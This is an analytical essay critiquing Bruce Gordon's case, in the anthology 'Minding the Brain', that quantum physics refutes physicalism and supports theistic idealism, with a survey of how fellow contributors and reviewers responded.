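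Minds also have no special role in the eraser experiment. Gordon told Mind Matters in 2022 that a measurement might or might not involve a conscious observer. When Egnor asked about a recording that nobody watches, Gordon appealed to decoherence, in which a system's interactions with its surroundings suppress visible interference. That is the standard answer, but it means an unwatched detector can do everything the experiment requires. But in the 2024 essay, Gordon writes of "unobserved (mind-independent) reality", as if "unobserved" and "mind-independent" meant the same thing. Jenann Ismael notes in *Why physics should care about the mind* that cosmologists usually treat the observer as a generic system within the universe, with no specific role for the mind.

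Gordon's "quantum Cheshire Cat" example has a similar weakness. In a 2014 experiment, neutrons seemed to take one path through a device while their spins took the other. Gordon takes this to show that properties can exist without anything that has them. But the experimenters inferred the separation from averages over neutrons selected by their final state, and critics have explained the same data as ordinary interference.

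### Are there any electrons?

Gordon's most radical conclusion comes from the theorems of Hegerfeldt and Malament. Malament's version makes four assumptions about a particle in a quantum theory that obeys relativity:

- The laws work the same way everywhere in space and time.
- The particle's energy has a lower limit. Without one, as Gordon told Mind Matters, a single electron could power the United States forever.
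- Nobody can find the particle in two separate places at once.
- A measurement in one region doesn't affect the odds of results in a region too far away for light to reach in time.

The key assumption is the lower limit on energy, which implies that a particle's chance of turning up in a given region can't stay at exactly zero for a while and then rise. If an electron were strictly inside a box at noon, it would have some chance of turning up on the far side of the galaxy an instant later, which conflicts with the last assumption. The assumptions are therefore consistent only if the chance of finding the particle in any bounded region, however large, is always zero.

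Gordon concludes from this that unobserved electrons exist nowhere, and he told Egnor that "there are no electrons." But the theorem does not distinguish observed electrons from unobserved ones. It concerns the probability of finding a particle when someone looks, and if it described electrons, no detector would ever click. Since detectors do click, the natural conclusion is that electrons are not strictly localizable particles.

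Malament drew that conclusion himself. The dogma in the title of his paper, "In Defense of Dogma", is that combining quantum mechanics with relativity requires a theory of fields. In quantum field theory, an electron is a disturbance in a field that fills space. Hans Halvorson and Rob Clifton strengthened the theorem in a paper Gordon cites, and they argue in the same paper that field theory explains why we seem to detect particles. Like the earth's gravitational field, a quantum field can be physical without fitting inside a box.

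Gordon has two replies. The first uses work by the philosopher David Baker, who argued that the most popular way of treating quantum fields as fundamental is mathematically equivalent to a description in terms of particle numbers, so the strongest objections to particles also apply to fields. This is a serious problem for that interpretation, but Baker responded by looking for a different physical account of what the theory describes.

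In his second reply, Gordon cites the Reeh-Schlieder theorem, which implies that operations in one small region of empty space can produce any state of the whole field to any desired accuracy. He calls this a flagrant violation of the rule that effects cannot travel faster than light. But physicists prove the theorem within theories that obey this rule. The theorem reflects entanglement in the vacuum. To get the distant state, an experimenter would have to keep only the runs with a suitable local result, and, as with the eraser, selecting data this way sends nothing to the distant region.

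These arguments depend on Gordon's definition of a material individual, which must have a definite value or a definite range of values for each property it possesses. Quantum physics is a problem for physicalism if "physical" means made of such things, but few physicalists now define it that way. According to Graham Oppy's *Against Idealism*, a central commitment of naturalism is that beings with minds arrived late in the history of the universe and have only local influence. Nonlocal correlations and the lack of localized particles don't conflict with that commitment, because quantum fields could have existed for billions of years before anyone had a mind.

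### Bohmian mechanics and many-worlds

In Bohmian mechanics, particles always have exact positions, and a pilot wave guides them. The theory is deterministic, and its probabilities come from our ignorance of where the particles started, just as with the coin. If the theory is true, Gordon's argument from irreducible chance fails at the first step.

Gordon's main objection to pilot-wave theory is that it doesn't fit well with relativity or field theory. He says that it fails to predict antimatter, and that once its supporters replace particles with fields, it no longer solves the measurement problem of why measurements have single definite results. He also told Egnor that the pilot wave is "occult" because it moves particles without transferring energy. Supporters have built versions in which particles appear and disappear, and others based on Paul Dirac's idea of a sea of negative-energy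 electrons, which can represent antimatter. These versions generally need an undetectable preferred "now", which many physicists dislike. Gordon is willing to accept a preferred "now" himself, so he can't object to that very strongly.

According to Hugh Everett's many-worlds interpretation, the wave function never collapses, and every possible result happens in its own branch of reality. Gordon asks what it could mean for one of three results to have a probability of one-third if all three are certain to occur. He also asks why reality should split in one way rather than another, since the mathematics allows many ways to divide a wave function. Everettians answer the second question with decoherence, which picks out stable branches resembling the world we see. David Wallace has answered the first by arguing that a rational person who expects to branch should weight each branch by the standard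 quantum probability. Critics reply that he builds much of what he wants to prove into his rules of rationality. Gordon fairly says that the debate is unsettled.

If the Everettians are right, Bell's theorem also gives Gordon's argument much less support. The proof assumes that each measurement has one result, but Everettians think each measurement has several. Many of them conclude that nothing nonlocal happens.

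Gordon's list of alternatives has gaps. His technical chapter considers only two nonlocal interpretations, Bohmian mechanics and the entangled whole. He gives no argument there against spontaneous collapse theories, in which wave functions collapse at random through a physical process, without an observer. He told Egnor that he hadn't given much thought to superdeterminism, and he treated it as a form of Bohmian mechanics or many-worlds. Superdeterminism is a separate idea, that the experimenters' choices of measurement direction are not independent of the predetermined results the particles carry. Most physicists find this implausible, but Gordon's objections to Bohmian mechanics and many-worlds don't refute it.

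Gordon suggests reinterpreting Everett's universal wave function, which describes every possible history of the universe, as an expression of God's complete knowledge of what could happen. In this view, God makes one history actual and gives us all a shared experience of it. Probabilities make sense again because only one result occurs.

This is a coherent picture for someone who already believes in God, and Gordon presents it as a way to incorporate many-worlds into theism. It also resembles Bohmian mechanics, because in both the wave function covers all possibilities and something nonlocal determines which one becomes real. Gordon objects that the pilot wave is gratuitous because it leaves every prediction unchanged, but a physicalist can make the same objection to a God who always chooses in line with the standard probabilities.

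### From no physical cause to a mind

Gordon's route from physics to God in the 2024 essay comes to this:

1. Some quantum events have no sufficient physical cause.
2. Everything that might have been otherwise has a sufficient explanation.
3. So something nonphysical explains these events.
4. Explanation must end in something that exists necessarily.
5. There were many possible worlds and no single best one, so this necessary being must have chosen among them for reasons.
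6. So it is a mind.

Physics supports only the first step. The second step, the principle of sufficient reason, is needed to infer a nonphysical cause from the lack of a physical one. Gordon made this inference when he told Egnor that whatever has no material explanation must have an immaterial one. Without the principle, the lack of a physical cause could mean that some events happen by chance. Arthur Fine, who supervised Gordon's dissertation, and the philosopher Bas van Fraassen have argued that the quantum correlations need no explanation. Gordon considers this view irrational, but no experiment could settle the disagreement.

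The fifth step introduces the mind, because an impersonal necessary being would satisfy the first four. Here Gordon adds that God ranks reasons perfectly, but a ranking gives no basis for choosing between equally good worlds.

The principle also applies to each photon at the mirror. If God has a sufficient reason for sending one photon through and another back, Gordon needs to explain why those reasons produce a pattern that looks exactly like chance. If God has no such reason, the photon's path is still unexplained. Gordon also needs his claim that there is no real matter for God to act on to reach idealism.

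### Quantum information

Gordon supports that claim by treating the quantum world as a kind of information. Quantum information is the information that the state of a quantum system can carry. Its basic unit, the qubit, can be in a superposition, or combination, of 0 and 1, but measuring it gives only one or the other. Nobody can make a perfect copy of an unknown qubit.

According to the 2024 essay, our experience rests on a "quantum-informational construct" with no material substance. Gordon reasons that wave functions are mathematical, and that mathematics describes only structure. He quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who held that a structure must be the structure of something, and that a real substance needs qualities of its own. In his technical chapter, Gordon uses the same point against ontic structural realists, who think structure is all there is. He proposes that minds and their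 experiences supply what is missing.

This point has some merit, but it has little to do with quantum theory. Bertrand Russell made much the same point about physics in general in 1927, and it would apply equally to a Newtonian world. It also doesn't favor idealism in particular. Panpsychists often argue that experience is the inner nature of the matter physicists describe from outside, and a physicalist can say that this inner nature is physical but unknown to us. The Essentia Foundation, an idealist organization, republished the essay with an added note saying that idealism is entirely compatible with naturalism.

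The word "information" can also make the argument look stronger than it is. Unlike a message between people, a qubit doesn't need a meaning or someone to understand it. In every laboratory, it is the state of a physical system, such as an ion or a superconducting circuit. Gordon can reply that the ion is only more structure, but then his conclusion rests on the argument from structure rather than on information.

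### Quantum theories of the brain

Several researchers instead connect quantum physics with consciousness by looking for quantum processes in the brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quantum Approaches to Consciousness* (2004, revised 2024) distinguishes these theories from those that apply quantum concepts to thought without referring to the brain, and from those that treat mind and matter as two aspects of one reality. Gordon's view fits none of the three, since he thinks the brain is part of what minds experience and doesn't produce consciousness.

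Gordon's view contrasts most clearly with that of Danko Georgiev, who also explains consciousness by quantum information. In *Quantum information theoretic approach to the mind–brain problem* (2020), Georgiev proposes that conscious experience consists of quantum information in the physical state of the brain. Nobody can directly observe a quantum state, and he uses this to explain why nobody else can observe your experiences. If he is right, quantum information supports a physical theory of the mind.

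The best-known quantum brain theory is orchestrated objective reduction, which the physicist Roger Penrose and the anesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff developed in the 1990s. They propose that quantum states form in microtubules, tiny tubes that help give nerve cells their shape, and that moments of consciousness occur when these states collapse. The usual objection is that the brain is too warm and wet for such states to last. In 2000 Max Tegmark calculated that they would last less than a trillionth of a second. Supporters disputed his assumptions and calculated much longer times.

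Wiest, a neuroscientist at Wellesley College who supports the theory, reviewed newer evidence in 2025. He cites experiments suggesting that inhaled anesthetics act on microtubules, reports of quantum effects in microtubules at room temperature, and a brain-scanning study that he takes as evidence of entanglement in living people. In one experiment from his own laboratory, rats given a microtubule-stabilizing drug took about 69 seconds longer to lose consciousness under anesthetic. This is suggestive, but microtubules also carry materials around the cell, so the drug could have delayed unconsciousness without any quantum effect. The evidence for entanglement is indirect, and according to a published critique, ordinary physics can account for the study's signal. The theory remains a minority view. If it succeeded, it would tie consciousness to a particular physical process, which Gordon does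 not want.

Chalmers and the philosopher Kelvin McQueen come closer to Gordon by exploring the idea that consciousness collapses the wave function. According to *Shan Gao, Consciousness and Quantum Mechanics* in the BJPS Review of Books, the simplest version of this idea implies that a sleeping brain could never begin to change into a waking one, so nobody would wake up, because conscious states could never enter a superposition. Chalmers and McQueen avoid this by making the collapse gradual and using integrated information theory to specify which states resist superposition.

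Gordon, too, holds that the conscious self is never in a superposition. He points to laboratory devices in which a current of billions of electrons flows both ways around a ring at once, and says that we observe this superposition from outside. But the experimenters only infer the superposition, from measurements that each give one ordinary result. Everettians also expect each experimenter to see one result, even though they think the experimenter is in a superposition. *Quantum Superpositions of Conscious States in a Minimal Integrated Information Model* (McQueen, Durham and Mueller, 2023) uses a very simple system to examine whether conscious states can be superposed. No experiment has yet tested this by putting a person in a superposition.

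## How other contributors and reviewers responded

The other main defender of idealism in *Minding the Brain* is Douglas Axe, a molecular biologist whose chapter comes just before Gordon's. Stewart Goetz and Charles Taliaferro defend substance dualism, and James Madden defends hylomorphism. William Dembski, a mathematician and philosopher prominent in the intelligent design movement, defends a view he calls informational realism.

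### Other routes away from physicalism

In *A Commonsense Defense of Idealism*, Axe (2024) argues from common sense rather than physics. He sorts everything into thinkers, their private thoughts, and things such as trees and galaxies, which make up the outside world. He then asks what reason thinkers could have to believe in things if they deal directly only with thoughts. Idealists avoid this problem by treating things as God's thoughts, which, as Mind Matters explains, leaves only thinkers and thoughts. Axe, a former dualist, considers dualism a good position to adopt after giving up physicalism, but not the best one to keep.

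His argument depends on the assumption that we deal directly only with our own thoughts. Axe quotes Thomas Reid, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, on the importance of common sense, but Reid rejected this assumption. Reid had once accepted Berkeley's whole system but later argued that we perceive trees and tables themselves rather than ideas of them. Dualists also appeal to common sense. Mind Matters introduces an excerpt on substance dualism by saying that philosophers who attack the view are attacking what all human beings innately believe. Most people who believe in souls also believe in physical objects, so common sense seems to favor the dualists.

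Axe and Gordon share one argument. Axe told Mind Matters (2024) that physicalists and dualists have trouble explaining why physics looks so much like mathematics, citing Eugene Wigner's remark about the "unreasonable effectiveness" of mathematics in science. Gordon makes a similar point about wave functions. But something can be described in numbers without being made of them, as a town is in a census. A dualist who believes in God can also say that God made matter orderly enough for mathematicians to describe.

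Hylomorphists disagree with Gordon about what physicalists get wrong. Gordon thinks no merely physical thing could have an experience. Aquinas treated sensation as something the body does, and argued for an immaterial soul from our ability to reason abstractly. In a conversation with Menuge and colleagues, Brian Krouse, one of the editors, said he didn't see why hylomorphists don't make more of sensations, since his dog seems to have them and they seem to fit very badly with the physical. The host, Pat Flynn, who leans toward hylomorphism, answered that Aquinas had a much broader idea of matter than people do today. A hylomorphist could therefore accept Gordon's conclusion that physicalism is false while rejecting his main reason for it.

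Other contributors wrote several later chapters about computers. Eric Holloway and Robert J. Marks argued that naturalists cannot account for human creativity, and Winston Ewert argued that people will never build an artificial intelligence that matches their own minds. Selmer Bringsjord and Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu argued that mathematical objects are not physical and that humans, who can grasp them, are not wholly physical either. Gordon does not discuss machines in his interview on chapter 8.

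### Three uses of information

Menuge, Dembski and Gordon all give information an important role, but they mean different things by it.

Menuge wants to explain how an immaterial mind can move a physical body. He told listeners that the two need something in common, and that information can fill this role because it comes in both mental and physical formats. For example, someone can write down an idea, and a reader of the marks then has the idea too. He thinks that a decision to raise an arm similarly activates a motor program in the brain, without the person needing to know the details. He told Mind Matters in 2021 that we couldn't act if we had to work out which nerve signals to send each time.

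This explains how a simple intention could produce a complicated movement, but not how the movement starts. Someone who clicks "print" doesn't need to know how a printer works, but they do have to press the mouse. Similarly, an immaterial mind has to make some first physical difference in the brain, and calling what passes between them information doesn't explain how it does so. The example of writing doesn't help much either, because a writer can already move their hand.

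Dembski's proposal is more radical. In Mind Matters' *William Dembski on Information and the Mind-Body Relationship* (2024), he defines information as the narrowing of possibilities. If he tells you he is on Earth, you learn nothing, because you knew that already. If he says he is in the United States, then in Texas, then just outside Denton, you learn more each time. Claude Shannon's theory measures this in bits. An outcome with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits, so learning which of eight equally likely outcomes happened gives you three bits, one for each time you halve the possibilities. Learning that it is either raining or not raining gives you zero bits, because that has a probability of 1.

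In *Can Informational Realism Help Sort Out the Mind–Body Problem?*, an excerpt from his chapter, Dembski (2024) says that to be real is to be able to exchange information. On this view, anything that has no informational contact with anything else, even indirectly, doesn't exist. He calls this a relational ontology, meaning that relations are more fundamental than the things they relate. He accepts that physical objects and bodies exist, but considers matter a "dispensable abstraction". This is supposed to dissolve the mind-body problem because minds no longer have to be constructed from matter.

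Dembski's main example is the Higgs boson, which physicists inferred from a characteristic pattern in the results of high-energy particle collisions. He concludes that information is more fundamental than matter. But the example only shows that we *learn* about matter through information, much as we learn about dinosaurs through fossils. A physicalist would accept this without concluding that information is more fundamental.

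Dembski partly concedes this. In Mind Matters' *The Primacy of Information Over Matter* (2024), he calls his view metaphysically minimalist. He allows that all information might be expressed through matter, though he considers that idea "utter nonsense". Yet in the excerpt he also says that informational realism is incompatible with materialism. A view that rules out materialism from the start isn't minimalist, whereas a materialist can adopt the view if it is only that we should follow the information wherever it leads.

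He also says that information is not limited by the speed of light, citing entangled electrons. By his definition, measuring one electron does narrow the possibilities for the other. But this can happen without anything traveling between them, as with the pair of gloves, and experimenters can't use the correlations to send a message.

In Gordon's view, minds come first, and information is what one mind gives to others. In the chapter 8 interview with Mind Matters, he calls our experience of the world "a form of divine communication to us" and says that when God makes one history of the universe actual, he creates the information that constitutes it. Menuge starts with minds and matter and puts information between them, while Dembski starts with information itself.

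Gordon's argument against structural realists also counts against Dembski. Gordon holds that a structure must be the structure of something, and an exchange of information similarly seems to need parties who exchange it. Dembski says he doesn't deny that things exist, but if each thing is only the information it gives to others, it is hard to see what information any of them has to give. Gordon can answer that minds have experiences to communicate. Menuge also avoids the problem, because he keeps both minds and matter, but he still has to explain how they interact. Gordon doesn't, because in his view there is no independent matter.

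### Dembski's objection to idealism

According to Salvo, Dembski argues against the idealists that we aren't just thoughts of God. In Genesis, God speaks the world into existence. A speaker can't take words back, and words are separate from the speaker in a way that thoughts are not. So a spoken creation can have free will, unlike a merely imagined one.

This doesn't count against Gordon as a point about people, because he doesn't think we are God's thoughts either. He even describes the physical world as something like speech.

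But Dembski has another objection that does apply to Gordon. He told Mind Matters about watching a computer-animated *Beauty and the Beast* and noticing that a lock of Belle's hair moved only when the animators adjusted it. He finds the same artificiality in idealism, where a mind has to make all the adjustments, and he prefers to think that God "sets the world free" in creating it. Gordon grants this freedom to souls but not to trees or rivers. On his account, when a branch falls, God gives everyone nearby the experience of a falling branch, and no wood pulls on any other wood.

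Many theists would be less troubled by this than Dembski is. Aquinas held that God keeps every created thing in existence at every moment, so even a material branch would depend entirely on God. But he also held that created things have real causal powers, which Gordon's branch lacks.

The difference seems to matter most when someone gets hurt. If one person hits another with a hammer, a dualist can say that the attacker's arm moved the hammer and the hammer caused the injury. On Gordon's view, the attacker makes the choice, but God directly supplies the victim's pain. Berkeley replied to this objection in his *Three Dialogues* that guilt lies in the will of the person who chooses to do wrong, and that using an instrument doesn't make anyone less responsible. The second point is a good one, because a God who made hammers and nerves, knowing exactly what they would do, doesn't escape responsibility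 by acting through them. So idealism makes the problem of evil more vivid, though perhaps not much harder to answer.

Dembski doesn't claim to have refuted idealism. He says he respects Berkeley and that idealists can keep most of common sense if they include God. He adds that his resistance to idealism may be a matter of temperament, and that with a different temperament he might have embraced idealism and perhaps placed informational realism under it.

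### Egnor and the editors

Michael Egnor responded most favorably. He met Gordon at a conference on the mind a few years before their interview, and told Mind Matters listeners that he arrived at the conference a "rather passionate dualist" and left "kind of a budding idealist". In Mind Matters' *From Physicalism to Idealism*, he says that Gordon "has started to convert me" and gives quantum mechanics as the main reason.

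Egnor is especially struck by the fact that electrons are all alike. Acorns vary in mass, so the mass of "the acorn" can only be an average, but every electron has exactly the same mass. He thinks this makes an electron more like an idea than a thing. Physicists instead explain the likeness by saying that electrons are all disturbances of one field and get their mass from it. Two dollars in a bank account are also exactly alike, and you can't ask which one you deposited first, as you could with coins. But exact likeness is hardly a sign of being mental, since one person's idea of an acorn may be quite different from another's.

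Egnor remains a hylomorphist. He thinks hylomorphism fits the evidence that abstract thought depends on the brain less than sensation does, and he asked Gordon why someone who gives idealism a hylomorphic structure shouldn't simply be a hylomorphist. Gordon replied that such a person would be one in a way, except that matter would exist only in experience. He said that idealists can distinguish abstract from concrete thought just as Thomists do. If so, the neuroscience Egnor has in mind gives no reason to prefer one view over the other.

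Egnor now describes idealism as his perspective "with some qualifications" in the Mind Matters conversation with Dembski, and he reads Aristotle as an idealist of sorts. He also told Menuge that the brain may be a thought in God's mind, "just like we are". That is Edwards's view, which Gordon rejects, so although Egnor has moved toward idealism, he does not fully share Gordon's version.

The editors were more reserved. Menuge calls himself an Augustinian dualist, meaning he thinks the soul is wholly present wherever the body has sensation. He says the idealists' best point is that physicalists, and even some dualists, rely on an outdated picture of matter as stuff with a definite location. He finds the idealist alternative exciting but does not hold it. When he discussed it with Egnor, he said the real test is whether idealists can account for everything that happens in something as complex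 as the brain, but he did not say they had done so.

Krouse compared choosing a theory of mind to choosing a favorite ice cream flavor, but said he leans toward substance dualism. He thinks dualists have good answers to the objection that mind and body could not interact. In an earlier episode with Menuge and colleagues, he described J. P. Moreland's idea of empirically equivalent theories, which predict the same data and so must be judged on philosophical grounds. Menuge agreed that evidence won't conclusively refute one metaphysical view in favor of another, though he thinks some of it fits non-physicalist views better. Gordon, by contrast, thinks quantum physics rules out real matter and therefore dualism.

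Marks, the third editor, described chapter 20 as being about "quantum consciousness" and went straight on to Penrose and Hameroff's theory, adding that he didn't really know of any research on the subject. Some exists, including the rat anesthesia experiment from Wiest's laboratory. Marks's brief description also doesn't show that Gordon supports Penrose and Hameroff, and Gordon rejects the idea that the brain produces consciousness.

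### Readers outside the book

The fullest published review appeared in Salvo in 2024. The reviewer, who edits books for Discovery Institute Press, finds the case against physicalism powerful, but she doesn't mention Gordon by name and says she mostly can't follow discussions of quantum theory.

Three endorsements came from people outside the institute, though the publisher chose which to print. The philosopher William Hasker, quoted in Mind Matters' *"Minding the Brain" Tops the Amazon Charts* (2023), recommends the book to both materialists and their opponents, and praises it for presenting many objections and alternatives instead of "a single, obviously superior alternative". Gordon does think one alternative, idealism, is superior, so Hasker's praise for the collection doesn't endorse Gordon's view. The other two endorsements, from the neurologist Andrew Knox and the mathematician Gregory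 Chaitin, appear in Mind Matters' *The Mind is More than the Brain* (2023) and don't mention Gordon. An unsigned blog synopsis from December 2024 doesn't mention him either.

A limited search, which didn't cover citation databases or individual journals, found no independent review of either chapter. Journals also often pass over anthologies from small presses whatever their quality, so the lack of reviews is not a judgment on Gordon's arguments. The closest thing to an independent response is the Essentia Foundation's note that idealism is compatible with naturalism, but it concerned his 2024 essay rather than these chapters.

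Stathis Psillos, whose chapter is next to Gordon's in the Routledge handbook, would be a natural critic, though his chapter is not a reply to Gordon. He is a leading defender of scientific realism, the view that successful scientific theories are at least roughly true of a world that doesn't depend on our minds. Gordon has to answer the well-known argument of realists like Psillos that it would be a miracle for theories about electrons to predict so much so accurately if nothing like electrons existed. Gordon can say that God coordinates our experiences so that we observe just what we would if there were electrons. A realist could then ask why God would give us such detailed evidence for things that aren't there. Berkeley's answer was that God never told anyone that matter exists, and that philosophers had drawn that conclusion by themselves.
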